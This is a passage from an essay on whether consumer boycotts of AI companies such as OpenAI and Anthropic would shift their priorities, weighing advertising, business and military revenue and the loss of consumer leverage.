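A lab that loses consumers may try harder to sell to advertisers or governments. If ten million people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI could make up the lost $2.4 billion a year by increasing its advertising revenue by 80 per cent, or by winning the equivalent of twelve government contracts worth $200 million a year each.

If a boycott made OpenAI rely more on advertising and business customers, some boycotters would dislike the result. More advertising would give the company a stronger reason to keep free users talking. Business customers already spend heavily on AI for programming, so relying on them more could push research towards agents that work for long periods without supervision. Many people who fear losing control of AI worry more about those agents than about consumer chatbots.

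A boycott probably wouldn't change a lab's priorities much, because the labs already want business from advertisers, companies and the military. OpenAI was selling advertisements, courting companies and working for the Pentagon while its consumer revenue was growing. Cancelled subscriptions don't create new demand from these customers. The main exception, as with leakage, is a lab so short of chips that it has been turning businesses away.

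Losing consumer revenue might make a lab less willing to refuse other customers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and within three months of their dispute the company's annualised revenue exceeded $47 billion. It could afford to lose the contract, though the government's wider retaliation could have cost it more. A lab struggling to pay for its data centres would find it harder to turn down a military customer that wanted fewer restrictions.

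Consumers who leave a lab also can no longer threaten to leave. Consumer anger was one of the pressures on OpenAI when it amended its Pentagon deal, and a company that sold only to armed forces and large businesses would have less reason to care about it. Boycotters keep some of that influence if they say what would bring them back, but those who intend never to return have much less unless they can persuade others to follow them.
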